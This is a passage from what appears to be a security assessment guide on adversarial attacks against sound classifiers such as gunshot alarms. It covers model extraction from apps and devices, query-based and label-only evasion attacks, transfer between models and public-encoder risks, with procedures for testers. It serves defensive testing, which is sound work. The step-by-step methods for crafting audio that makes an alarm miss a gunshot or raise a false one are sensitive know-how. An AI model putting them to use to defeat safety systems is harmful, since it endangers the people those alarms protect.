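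That may be too high for apps that encrypt their models today. *THEMIS* (2025) reports a small trial in which an established extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models from real apps. The method extracted some models without the information needed to use them, such as how to prepare the input, and in other cases it did not recognise the app's decryption routine. With a failure rate of one half, the combined figure falls to about 70%.

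The largest survey, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), examined about 210,000 Android apps and found a lower success rate for extraction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on users' own devices, puts that rate at 49% for all models and 34% when each distinct model is counted once. None of these rates is specific to sound classifiers, but they all indicate that hiding a model inside an app is unreliable protection.

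Having the model file does not quite give an attacker white-box access. Developers usually compile a model for a phone into a form that can only run forwards, from input to output. An attacker who wants gradients has to rebuild a version that also runs backwards, which takes extra work but is often possible. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a reverse-engineering method, REOM, that achieved 89% on 244 compiled models, compared with 10% for a competing approach. Another tool, DeMistify, extracted models from 1,511 apps and got 83% of them to run. Even a model that only runs forwards is useful, because the attacker can query it at home as often as they like, see every score, and alert nobody.

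Operating systems also contain models. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes, mostly from system software that anyone can download. In 368 of them, the learned parameters were stored without encryption. On one test device running iOS 26.1, they counted 320 model files, 17 of which were for sound analysis. They also tried to convert 855 compiled models into a form that ordinary desktop tools can load and run, and succeeded with 155. They don't say how many of those 155 were sound models, so it's unclear whether this method would give an attacker a working sound classifier. If it would, a copy taken from one kind of device might also match the model on another, since all 22 of the tablet models stored in one common format were identical, byte for byte, to the phone versions.

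Getting the model out of a sealed device on a wall takes more effort. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, an attacker with physical access or high-level software access to a device can copy the complete model from its storage. If the maker has locked the storage, the chip's power consumption can still leak information about the model. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* describes such an attack on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks, with success rates up to 96.7% under "closed-world" conditions and 87.5% under "open-world" ones. In such work, closed-world usually means the attacker knows which set of models the hidden one comes from. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reviews these methods and reports practical limitations in tests on a commercial chip. A burglar is unlikely to bother,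 but a criminal group that plans to defeat the same alarm in hundreds of shops might, since it only has to buy and open one unit.

An assessor should assume white-box access for any classifier that runs on something the public can buy or download, unless the maker can show otherwise. This assumption does not apply to a classifier that runs on the maker's own server. For example, a thief who took a ShotSpotter sensor off a roof would not get the classifier.

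### Query access

An attacker who can only submit audio can't compute the model's gradients, but can use the scores it returns instead. *SirenAttack* showed this for sound events in 2019, using a search method called particle swarm optimisation. The attacker starts with 25 random noise patterns, or "particles", adds each to the recording and submits the 25 results. For each result, they subtract the target label's score from the highest score among the other labels. The Carlini–Wagner attack tries to minimise the same kind of difference.

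Each particle then moves in a direction that combines its current heading, the direction of the best pattern it has found, and the direction of the best pattern any particle has found. The attacker submits the 25 new versions and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. If the label still hasn't changed, they keep the best pattern, replace the others with random ones and start again.

Suppose a gunshot clip scores 0.80 for "gunshot" and 0.05 for "dog bark", a gap of 0.75. Adding one pattern to the clip reduces the gap to 0.74, and adding another increases it to 0.76. The classifier still labels the clip a gunshot in both cases, but the attacker now knows that the first pattern is the one to follow. Repeating this thousands of times can lead the attacker to a version of the clip that the classifier mislabels.

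Du and colleagues used the method to make classifiers mistake threatening sounds for harmless ones, such as a gunshot for a dog bark. They tried 150 pairs of sounds from each of three public datasets on three fairly simple models. The attack succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and took an average of 4.5 to 10 minutes per clip. Its changes were much louder than those of the white-box attacks on classifiers, with average SNRs of 13 to 22 dB.

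Newer models seem to resist this better. In a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Piraeus, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos applied particle swarm search and a related method to several current architectures. Despite the title, the results concern classification, because the two datasets it names, UrbanSound8K and ESC-50, have one label per clip. The highest success rate was 76%, against a version of a pretrained model called AudioCLIP at an SNR of 5 dB. At that level, the added sound has more than half the amplitude of the original and is plainly audible. At 15 to 20 dB, success fell to 40–50% on the vulnerable models and below 20% on the more robust ones. PaSST, a transformer, was among the more resistant models.

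Alexandropoulos also tested a denoising network in front of the classifier, which lowered the attack's success rate by 5–10%. Used as a detector, the network flagged about a third of the altered clips and no unaltered ones. That could be enough for a platform to notice an attacker who sends thousands of queries from one account.

#### How many queries it takes

Du and colleagues report how many minutes their attack took, not how many queries it made, but their settings allow an estimate. Each run used 25 particles over 30 rounds, or 750 queries, and they allowed up to 300 runs, for a maximum of 225,000 queries. The average attack presumably used far fewer.

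The search is harder when the model returns only a label. In the example above, the model would have returned "gunshot" for both patterns, and the attacker would have learned nothing from either. Label-only attacks instead start with a recording that the model already gives the wanted label, then gradually make it more like the original, checking at each step that the label stays the same.

Early "success" in a label-only attack is almost meaningless, as *MixedTruth* (2026) illustrates. It introduces TruMix, a classifier that judges whether the speech and the background in a recording are real or synthetic, and tests it with 2,000 attempts at a label-only attack called HopSkipJump. After 100 queries, nearly every recording had the wrong label the attacker wanted, but only 0.13% of them, about three recordings, met all the conditions for a valid evasion, such as keeping the words and the speaker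 recognisable. After 5,000 queries, the share was 9.75%. A gunshot recording has no words to preserve, so attacks on sound event classifiers may succeed more often. But a recording that no longer resembles a gunshot still shouldn't count as a successful evasion.

Attacks on image classifiers appear to need a similar or larger number of queries. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), label-only attacks generally need 10,000 to 50,000 queries to make the classifier output a label the attacker has chosen.

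| Attack | What the model returns | Queries per recording or image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SirenAttack*, sound events | Scores | 750 per run, at most 225,000 | 80–93% success |
| *MixedTruth*, real or synthetic audio | Label only | 100 | 0.13% valid |
| *MixedTruth*, real or synthetic audio | Label only | 5,000 | 9.75% valid |
| *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, images | Label only | 10,522 on average | Chosen wrong label |

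Some attacks need far fewer queries. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list GenDroid, an attack on models in mobile devices, as having a 99% success rate with 77 queries. The number of queries depends on what the model returns, how large a change the attacker accepts and how good the starting point is, so an assessor shouldn't treat any single number as a safe limit.

Starting from a public model can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* also describes a combined attack, in which the attacker first crafts a change on a public image model and then uses queries only to refine it. The average fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images took no more than 12, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. A limit of a few hundred queries a day would typically delay the ordinary attack by weeks, but the combined attack would still finish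 on the first day for at least half of the images. Nobody seems to have published the same test for sound events, and it would be worth doing.

#### Which systems answer queries

A commercial service that returns a score for every sound is the easiest target. The provider can make attacks harder by returning labels without scores and limiting the number of requests. An upload filter reveals less, since the attacker learns only whether the platform accepted the file. If the platform allows each account 100 uploads a day, 5,000 queries take 50 days with one account, or can be done in one day with 50 accounts.

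An installed sensor that returns no score is even harder to attack. The attacker has to play each version aloud and watch for an alarm. At one attempt every ten seconds, 5,000 attempts take 14 hours, and passing traffic or a slamming door can change the result from one attempt to the next. When no alarm sounds, the attacker can't tell how close they were to triggering one. For a bypass, the search has to keep crossing the line between alarm and no alarm, and each alarm may bring a guard.

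An attacker who wants to set off a false alarm has little reason to use the label-only method unless the sound must also seem harmless to people nearby. The method would start from a sound that already sets off the alarm, such as a recorded gunshot, and a hoaxer who has one could simply play it.

ShotSpotter gives an attacker even less information. A hoaxer who plays a sound and sees no police arrive cannot tell whether the classifier discarded it, a reviewer dismissed it, or the patrol was busy elsewhere.

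Products on general sale lose much of this protection, because an attacker can buy one and experiment at home, where nobody responds to the alarm. *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (dos Santos and Nilizadeh, 2021) reports similar experiments on Google's Nest devices, whose models are hidden, although these used ordinary noise rather than a guided search. With a loudspeaker, a microphone and a script that reads the device's notifications, an attacker could make thousands of attempts over a few nights. So when a maker says that its sensor gives attackers no feedback, the assessor should ask whether the owner gets notifications and whether anyone can buy the sensor.

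### No contact with the model

In some systems, the classifier runs on the maker's server, outsiders never see its output, and nobody can buy a unit to practise on. Such a system is safe from attacks that need its gradients or its output. An attacker can still craft a sound on a substitute model, which requires only a computer and perhaps a public dataset with similar labels.

Du and colleagues wanted to attack commercial speech recognition services that returned a transcript but no scores, and judged a direct attack very difficult, if possible at all. Instead, they crafted 500 altered voice commands on their own model and submitted them to six speech recognition systems. Depending on the system, between 10% (Google) and 40% (Sphinx, which is open source) were transcribed as the word the attackers had chosen. These rates are for spoken words and 2019 systems, so they don't carry over to gunshots,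 but the experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes fool a hidden model without useful feedback from it.

The most effective attacks on sound event classifiers don't establish what an attacker can do without the model's weights or scores. Su and colleagues and Bhattacharya and colleagues had the target's weights, and Ntalampiras almost certainly did too. Du and colleagues had its scores, which the particle swarm search in the Piraeus thesis also requires. Keeping the model on a server and returning nothing is a good defence against all of these attacks. Whether it is enough depends on how often a change crafted to fool one sound classifier also fools one trained by someone else.

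## Measure transfer between separately trained models

A tester can answer that question by running the kind of attack an outsider would have to use and counting how often it works. The test doesn't require the product's weights. An alarm's maker can run it, and so can a buyer who can feed sound files to the product and read its labels.

### How to run the test

The tester first chooses the substitute models. At least one should be a public classifier or a model trained on a public dataset with similar labels, because a realistic outsider would use one of these. Another should have the same front end as the product and similar training data, because an attacker may guess these details or learn them from a former employee.

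The tester then takes a set of clips, picks a wrong label for each, and crafts attacks on each substitute at a set loudness. The tester drops clips whose attack failed on the substitute or that the product mislabels when clean, submits the rest to the product, and counts how many labels changed and how many changed to the chosen label. For a gunshot alarm, it makes sense to test gunshots altered to seem harmless separately from harmless sounds altered to seem like gunshots, since an average over all labels can hide a weakness.

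A small test leaves a wide margin of error. If 5 of 100 altered clips fool the product, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. Even if none of 100 clips fools it, a true rate of 3% remains possible.

### What transferred in 2020

Subramanian and colleagues followed this procedure in 2020 with VGG13 as the only substitute. Their attack worked on VGG13 for 1,479 of about 1,600 test clips, and they ran the altered clips through four other models. The CRNN is VGG13 with a recurrent layer at the end, which processes the sound in order. The GCNN is VGG13 with gated convolutions, which learn how much of each pattern to let through. The other two are DenseNets, in which each layer passes its input along together with its output. One takes a log-mel spectrogram with a hop of 128 samples instead of 512, and the other takes the raw waveform.

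| Target model | Clips counted | Label changed | Changed to the chosen label | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 1,252 | 518 (41.4%) | 296 (23.64%) | 13 |
| GCNN | 1,253 | 550 (43.9%) | 383 (30.6%) | 14 |
| DenseNet, spectrogram | 1,335 | 119 (8.9%) | 3 (0.2%) | 3 |
| DenseNet, raw audio | 1,241 | 56 (4.5%) | 2 or 3 (0.2%) | 1 |

The clip counts follow from the published percentages. The last column shows how many changed labels would match the attacker's choice by chance. This is one in 40, because the dataset has 41 labels and a changed label could be any of the other 40.

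Of the clips that fooled the CRNN, 57% (23.64 of the 41.4 percentage points) got exactly the label the attacker had picked for VGG13. On the GCNN, it was 70%. Chance would give 2.5%, so whatever pushed VGG13 towards "knock" evidently pushed these two models the same way. On the DenseNets, five or six of 175 changed labels matched the attacker's choice, about as many as random labels would produce.

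Of the 1,600 clips, 32% changed the CRNN's label and 18% made it output the attacker's chosen label. About one clip in 500 made the spectrogram DenseNet output the attacker's chosen label.

The attacks worked best on clips the target model was already unsure about. The CRNN gave the correct label an average probability of 0.59 on clean clips that later fooled it and 0.74 on those that did not. For the raw-audio DenseNet, the figures were 0.57 and 0.90. (The paper's text calls this a positive correlation between probability and transfer, but its own table shows the reverse.)

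Some sounds were also much easier to attack than others. On the CRNN, 88% of the fireworks clips transferred, about twice the average. On the spectrogram DenseNet, 41% of the electric piano clips transferred, against an average of 8.9%. With only about 30 clips per label, some of the spread is chance, but chance could hardly explain a gap that large. The paper lists only the three most transferable labels for each model, and gunshot is not among them, so an assessor who cares about gunshots has to measure the transfer rate on gunshot clips.

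### Is it transfer, or would any noise do?

The study has no comparison with plain noise of the same loudness, which is a real gap for the DenseNets. A classifier that is unsure of a clip may change its answer whenever any noise is added, and a tester would then mistake this general sensitivity to noise for a successful attack.

In 2019, Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB changed 21% of labels across the same five models. The changes in 2020 averaged about 29 dB, roughly a third of that amplitude, so plain noise at that level would have changed fewer labels, though nobody measured how many. Plain noise could account for a large part of the 4.5% and 8.9%, especially since the new labels were no better than random and the raw-audio DenseNet failed mainly on clips it classified with low confidence. Sensitivity to noise cannot explain the results on the CRNN and GCNN,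 because random noise would not be expected to steer a model towards the attacker's label.

A tester can easily check how many label changes are due to the crafting by adding noise to the same clips at the same SNR. If noise changes 3% of labels and the crafted audio changes 4.5%, the crafting accounts for only 1.5 percentage points. The other 3 points still matter to the owner, but they are a reliability problem that traffic or rain could cause as easily as an attacker.

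### Quieter attacks transfer less

In 2019, the same five models had looked much safer. With VGG13 as the substitute, the share of attacks that fooled each of the other models was:

| Target model | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 5.9% | 41.4% |
| GCNN | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| DenseNet, spectrogram | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet, raw audio | 0% | 4.5% |

The main reason is probably loudness. The changes crafted on VGG13 in 2019 averaged about 52 dB, more than 20 dB quieter than those of 2020, and the attacks could stop as soon as the label flipped. After DeepFool, VGG13 gave the new label an average probability of only 0.22. A clip that barely crosses VGG13's boundary will not cross another model's boundary if that boundary lies a little further away.

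The two studies also calculated their percentages differently, but this explains little of the difference between their results. The 2019 percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 492, the total number of attacks when two methods are each applied to 246 clips. The 2020 percentages exclude clips that the target model misclassified even without an attack. Excluding such clips from the 2019 figures would raise a rate of 6.3% to about 7.5%.

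The 2019 results also suggest that loudness matters. Attacks crafted on the raw-audio DenseNet, at 42 to 46 dB, fooled VGG13, the CRNN and the GCNN 2% to 3% of the time. Attacks crafted on the spectrogram DenseNet, at about 55 dB, fooled them 0.8% to 1.6% of the time, even though that model's input is much closer to theirs. These rates represent only 4 to 15 clips per pair of models, but they count against the idea that input similarity matters most.

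Speech denoisers, which strip background noise from a voice, give a more extreme example. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four of them with sound hidden under the speech. They estimated how loud the added sound could be at each moment and frequency without being noticed, then stayed 12 dB below that level. In a listening test, 15 audio specialists picked out the altered recordings 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

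With white-box access, these attacks could turn the output of all four denoisers into gibberish, though they often failed on one. When Schwarzer and colleagues ran audio crafted on one denoiser through another, the second worked about as well as usual. The attacks did not even transfer between three published versions of the same denoiser, Demucs. The researchers then made the attack easier by removing the 12 dB margin and crafting each attack on two versions at once. The third version's output got slightly worse but remained intelligible.

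They contrast this with earlier work by Dong and colleagues, in which audible attacks on denoisers did transfer. The comparison with classifiers is imperfect, because an attacker has to ruin several seconds of a denoiser's output, whereas a small change can flip a classifier's label if the input is near the boundary between two labels. Still, the denoiser results fit the pattern of 2019 and 2020 and suggest that an attacker without access to the model has to choose between an inaudible change and one that transfers.

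A transfer rate is hard to interpret without the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which it was measured. A tester should repeat the measurement at several levels, say 50, 40, 30 and 20 dB, because a product that resists an attack at 50 dB may not resist a louder one at 30 dB. How loud the attack can be depends on the setting. For example, an attacker trying to get past an automatic upload filter can add audible hiss because no one is listening.

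### How much a different front end protects

Subramanian and colleagues instead attributed the gap between 40% and under 10% in their 2020 results to the front end, and wrote that transfer is "almost non-existent" when the input representation differs. If they are right, an owner could get useful protection just by choosing unusual spectrogram settings and keeping them secret.

Their experiment cannot establish this, because the DenseNets differ from VGG13 in much more than the front end. One competition team built VGG13, the CRNN and the GCNN as variations on a single design. Another team built the DenseNets, which have a different architecture and average eight separate outputs to produce a final answer. In 2019 the DenseNets also gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.95, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the other three models. Any of these differences could reduce transfer.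 Su and colleagues describe both studies as an initial exploration under relatively simple conditions, which seems fair.

A direct test would train VGG13 twice on the same data, with hops of 512 and 128, and measure transfer between the two copies. The closest experiment in the study was training VGG13 without z-score normalisation, the routine rescaling of inputs by the mean and spread of the training set. Transfer to the CRNN and GCNN hardly changed, at 38.9% and 41.9%, so an attacker can get that detail wrong with little loss of transfer.

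#### A counterexample from music

In an earlier study, *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) found that attacks transferred strongly between networks with very different inputs. They trained one network on spectrograms and another on raw waveforms, both to sort music into ten genres. They altered the spectrograms to fool the first network, turned them back into audio and gave the audio to the second. The second network's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%, so at least 64% of the tracks it had labelled correctly now got a wrong label.

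Rebuilding audio from a spectrogram can distort it, because a spectrogram records the strength of each frequency but not the exact timing of its wave. Koerich and colleagues kept the timing from the original recording and tested the procedure on unaltered tracks. The waveform network was still 78% accurate on those, so the rebuilding did not cause its lower accuracy on the altered tracks.

The altered audio had an SNR of about 20 dB, so the added sound had nearly three times the amplitude of the changes in the 2020 study. Koerich and colleagues did not report what plain noise at 20 dB would do, but one of their results suggests that general disturbance caused much of the damage. An attack with many gradient steps did more damage than a single-step attack on the spectrogram network, but less on the waveform network, where accuracy was 33% after the many-step attack and 28% after the single-step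 one. The many-step attack had apparently adapted to the spectrogram network and so transferred less well.

A different front end did not protect the music classifier at 20 dB, and it is unclear whether it protected the DenseNets at 29 dB. An owner should not rely on this defense without measuring transfer.

#### Three kinds of spectrogram

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, asked whether some front ends make transfer easier even when the attacker's model and the target share them. They compared a plain Fourier spectrogram with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the mel spectrogram's overall shape, and with a wavelet spectrogram. The wavelet spectrogram uses short pulses instead of the endless waves of Fourier analysis, so it locates sounds more precisely in time. For each kind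 of input, they trained three image-style networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet) on three collections of everyday sounds and measured transfer between every pair of networks.

| Input | Average transfer | Range across pairs | Best ResNet-18 accuracy on UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 58% | 48–69% | 71% |
| Fourier spectrogram | 62% | 52–74% | 92% |
| Wavelet spectrogram | 69% | 51–77% | 95% |

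The averages come from the 18 published ratios for each input. Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend MFCCs for lowering the transfer rate. That looks like a poor trade-off on these figures, because the owner would lose more than 20 points of accuracy on street sounds to reduce transfer from 62% or 69% to 58%.

All of these rates are higher than any in the 2020 study, probably in large part because the researchers altered the spectrograms directly. A real attacker has to supply audio, and many altered spectrograms match no possible recording. Overlapping windows share samples, so neighbouring columns of a spectrogram cannot change independently, and an MFCC summary discards information that the attacker would have to invent. Koerich and colleagues left mel spectrograms out of their transfer test because even unaltered music was very noisy when converted back to audio.

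When Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked raw-audio networks instead of spectrogram classifiers, they reduced accuracy by about 30%, but multiplying the altered waveform by a small random number, which only changes the volume, restored the correct label. Their spectrogram figures are best read as an upper range for classifiers that share a front end, and can't be used to estimate transfer between classifiers with different front ends.

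#### Evidence from speech recognition

Researchers have studied transfer failure more closely in speech recognition, where attacks that try to force a chosen transcript usually do not transfer. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022) identified six factors that affect transfer: input type, the use of MFCCs, recurrent layers, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length.

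The first two factors concern the front end, which gives some support to the 2020 interpretation. The third may explain a small difference in the 2020 table. The CRNN, which has a recurrent layer, changed its label nearly as often as the GCNN but switched to the chosen label less often. The last two should make sound event classifiers easier targets than speech recognisers, because a classifier picks one label out of a few dozen, while a speech recogniser has to output a string of words from a large vocabulary.

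### Why attacks transfer at all

Transfer is odd because the attacker tunes tens of thousands of audio samples to the weights of one model, yet a model with different weights makes the same mistake. Two common and closely related explanations are that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same features of the sound, and that their gradients point in similar directions.

#### Aligned gradients

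The gradient explanation can be written down exactly for small changes. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, set it out for speech recognisers, and the same reasoning holds for any classifier. Let L(x) be the target model's loss on a recording x, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct answer. If the attacker adds a small change δ, the new loss is approximately

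L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

where ∇L is the target's gradient. An attacker with white-box access points δ along this gradient. An attacker with only a substitute points it along the substitute's gradient instead. If both changes have the same energy, and θ is the angle between the two gradients, then

extra loss from the transfer attack = cos θ × extra loss from the white-box attack

The attack keeps its full effect when the two models' gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1) and has no effect when they are at right angles (cos θ = 0).

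If cos θ is 0.1, the transfer attack has a tenth of the effect on the target model, so the attacker must make the change ten times larger, or 20 dB louder. A change that just fools the substitute at 50 dB would need to grow to 30 dB to fool the target, which is close to the gap between the 2019 and 2020 experiments. The match may be a coincidence, since neither study measured the angle and the approximation gets worse as the change grows. But the calculation shows how a model can look safe at 50 dB and vulnerable at 30 dB.

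For two-second clips, a cosine of 0.1 between two models' gradients would be substantial agreement. Two random directions among 64,000 samples have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value on average. If the gradients of separately trained models were unrelated, the attacker would need a change about 300 times larger, or 50 dB louder, than for the model the attack was computed on. An attack that started 50 dB below the original sound would become as loud as that sound. The transfer that researchers observe at around 30 dB below the original therefore requires the models to have something in common.

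#### Similar functions

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks trained on similar data for similar goals learn roughly the same function from input to output, even if they compute it differently. A change to the input that harms one network therefore also harms the other, but a change to one network's internal values need not, because those values mean something different in the other network.

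They prove this for a simple case. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation, a list of H numbers, and w contains their weights. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the networks give identical answers to every input, and any altered input that fools one fools the other. But adding δ directly to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the strongest such attack on the first network has, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second, or 3.5% when H = 512.

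Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images fooled the other copies nearly as often as the copy they were made for. Changes to internal layers mostly failed on the other copies but occasionally worked at the first layer, where the representations have had the least chance to diverge.

This account fits the 2022 results well. An altered spectrogram is an internal change relative to the waveform, but every network in that comparison used the same spectrogram, so there was no Q between them. The account also helps to explain why VGG13's attacks carried over to the CRNN and GCNN. It is less informative about classifiers from different makers, because they do not compute the same function and the proof gives no rule for how fast transfer declines as their functions diverge.

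One image result also complicates the loudness explanation, because larger changes were more effective on the original model but did not transfer better. But the largest change in that test was only four times the smallest, while the 2019 and 2020 audio attacks differ by a factor of more than ten.

#### What distillation shows

If transfer depends on how similar the two models' functions are, an attacker should do better with a substitute that imitates the target. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another model's probabilities instead of the correct labels. They trained one VGG13 to copy the spectrogram DenseNet and another to copy the CRNN. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of labels that changed, and the second is the share that changed to the chosen label.

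| VGG13 learned from | CRNN | GCNN | DenseNet, spectrogram | DenseNet, raw audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct labels | 41.4% / 23.64% | 43.9% / 30.6% | 8.9% / 0.2% | 4.5% / 0.2% |
| The spectrogram DenseNet | 43.1% / 9.2% | 37.5% / 8.5% | 12.2% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 0.2% |
| The CRNN | 41.4% / 9.2% | 36.7% / 9.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

Copying the CRNN with VGG13 did not improve transfer to the CRNN. Copying the spectrogram DenseNet raised transfer to it from 8.9% to 12.2%, but transfer to the raw-audio DenseNet, which VGG13 had not copied, rose by the same proportion. VGG13 did seem to learn something about particular sounds, as transfer of flute clips to the spectrogram DenseNet rose from 34% to 57%.

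This need not count against the theory, because distillation matches the two models only on the training clips. Two functions can agree at 9,000 points and still have gradients that point in different directions at each of them, and the attack depends on the gradients.

The fall in hits on the chosen label, from 24% and 31% to about 9%, is harder to interpret because the researchers distilled the VGG13 and dropped mixup at the same time. The original VGG13, the CRNN and the GCNN all used mixup, which blends pairs of clips and their labels, but the distilled versions did not. The shared training recipe may have kept the models' gradients aligned, and dropping mixup may have caused the fall. If so, an attacker would gain more by imitating how a product's maker trains its models than by copying the product's answers.

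Distillation also requires the target's probabilities for thousands of clips, so an attacker without query access, who most needs transfer, cannot use it.

#### Do classifiers listen for the same things?

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, tested for shared features without attacking any model. They removed frequencies from a recording until they had roughly the smallest set that one model still labelled the same way, with at least half its original confidence. Then they gave this minimal signal to other models trained for the same task. If the models rely on the same features, a minimal signal found with one should get the same label from the others.

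| Task | Models | Other models agreed | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | 5 | 18% | About 14% |
| Music genre | 5 | 26% | 10% |
| Fake speech, first dataset | 3 | 55% | 50% |
| Fake speech, second dataset | 3 | 48% | 50% |

The chance column assumes that a model misled by an attack outputs a random label. Transfer was much higher for fake speech than for the other tasks, as Kelly and Chockler emphasise, but fake speech detection has only two labels, so models would agree about half the time by chance. Only the genre models agreed clearly more often than chance.

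These models mostly recognise a full recording correctly, so they evidently reach the same answers in different ways. Kelly and Chockler note that their rates are broadly in line with those of transfer attacks and suggest that the two may be connected, but this is unconfirmed. A recording with most of its frequencies missing is unlike anything in a model's training data, and none of the three tasks involves sound events.

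Their most useful result for a tester is that agreement between two models can differ greatly by direction. One emotion model accepted 79% of another's minimal signals, while the second accepted under 2% of the first's. The cosine in the gradient formula is the same in both directions, so gradient alignment alone would not predict this gap. Transfer rates can also differ by direction. In 2019, attacks crafted on the raw-audio DenseNet fooled VGG13 3% of the time, and attacks crafted on VGG13 never fooled the raw-audio DenseNet. A tester has to measure transfer from models an attacker could obtain to the product, because transfer in the reverse direction may be quite different.

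#### Overfitting to the substitute

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the robustness of the added sound may matter more for transfer than how similar the models are. On this view, a typical attack fails to transfer because it exploits quirks of the substitute model. The paper points to CommanderSong, an attack on speech recognition whose designers made the altered audio withstand random noise. The altered audio then also worked on a commercial recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek.

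The music result supports this, since the single-step attack transferred better than the refined one. The denoiser result also supports it, since three versions of one program did not share their weaknesses. The two views are compatible. In terms of the formula, an attacker can look for a substitute model whose gradient is closer to the target's, or for a change that depends less on any single model's gradient.

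### Better transfer attacks

The 2020 rates came from an attack that was not designed to transfer between models. Speech researchers have since built attacks for that purpose, and their results suggest that higher rates are possible.

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, add a second goal to an existing attack. Besides fooling the substitute, the altered recording has to resemble a real recording of the words the attacker wants, as judged by an early layer of a separate public speech model. The attacker minimises

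original attack loss + β · (1 − similarity)

where similarity is the cosine between the layer's response to the altered recording and its response to the real one, and β sets how much the resemblance counts. The early layers respond to basic acoustic patterns, which different recognisers treat in much the same way. Later layers worked less well. This agrees with the image experiment of Gupta and colleagues, in which only the first layer showed any sign of transfer.

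They crafted attacks on 200 speech clips with an older open recogniser, DeepSpeech2, as the substitute, and counted a success when more than half of the characters in the target's transcript were wrong. With the Carlini–Wagner attack as the starting point, the results were:

| Target recogniser | Original attack | With the added goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| iFlytek | 26% | 62% |
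| Whisper-large-v3 | 29.5% | 60% |

The average SNR was 8.8 dB in both cases, so extra loudness cannot explain the improvement. The method also made two other attacks more successful on all three recognisers.

At that level, however, the added sound has more than a third of the speech's amplitude, and anyone would hear it. An automated rating system scored the altered recordings at about 1.7 out of 5 for quality. Success also required only that the recognisers get the words wrong, not that they output words the attacker chose, so the closest equivalent for a sound classifier is a bypass.

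Jin and colleagues did not test sound events, and nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment, though it would be easy to set up. A tester would alter a dog bark to resemble a real gunshot in the early layers of a public audio model, then try it on classifiers from other makers. The tester would also need to try the same bark with an actual gunshot mixed in at the same level, because at 9 dB a change designed to resemble a gunshot may amount to a faint gunshot. If the mixed recording fools the classifiers just as often, the crafted change gives the attacker no advantage.

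Attackers can also craft one change against several substitute models at once, in the hope that a change that fools all of them will fool other models too. The evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues say such ensembles learn more common features but take a lot of computing. Crafting a change against two versions of Demucs helped only slightly against the third, and Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from using up to seven image classifiers. A tester with the computing time should still include an ensemble, since a determined attacker would try one.

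Targeted attacks on speech recognisers generally don't transfer, but *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that they do between recognisers based on self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Developers often download such a model and adapt it instead of training their own, so two products built that way may not be separately trained. Torp and colleagues exploit a shared public encoder in attacks that need no queries.

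## Find out whether the system is built on a public encoder

A developer can build a gunshot detector by downloading a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and adding a small output layer that turns the embedding into labels. They can freeze the encoder, which leaves its weights as downloaded, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own recordings. Either way, they need far fewer labelled gunshots than they would to train a new network from scratch.

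If a product is built on a public encoder, an attacker can download the same encoder and gain white-box access to much of the product's network, even if the maker keeps the finished product on a server and returns nothing to outsiders. Transfer rates between separately trained models are a poor guide to attacks on such a product, so an assessor needs to know where the encoder came from.

### What comes with the download

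Popular encoders include PANNs, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, BEATs and CLAP. PANNs are convolutional networks trained on AudioSet, a collection of about two million labelled YouTube clips. BEATs is a transformer that learns largely from unlabelled audio. CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) learns from recordings paired with written descriptions, and several groups have released their own versions of it.

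Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, trained a version known as LAION-CLAP on up to 2.5 million recordings. It has one encoder for sound and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Write aᵢ for the embedding of recording i and tᵢ for the embedding of its description. For each recording in a batch, training reduces

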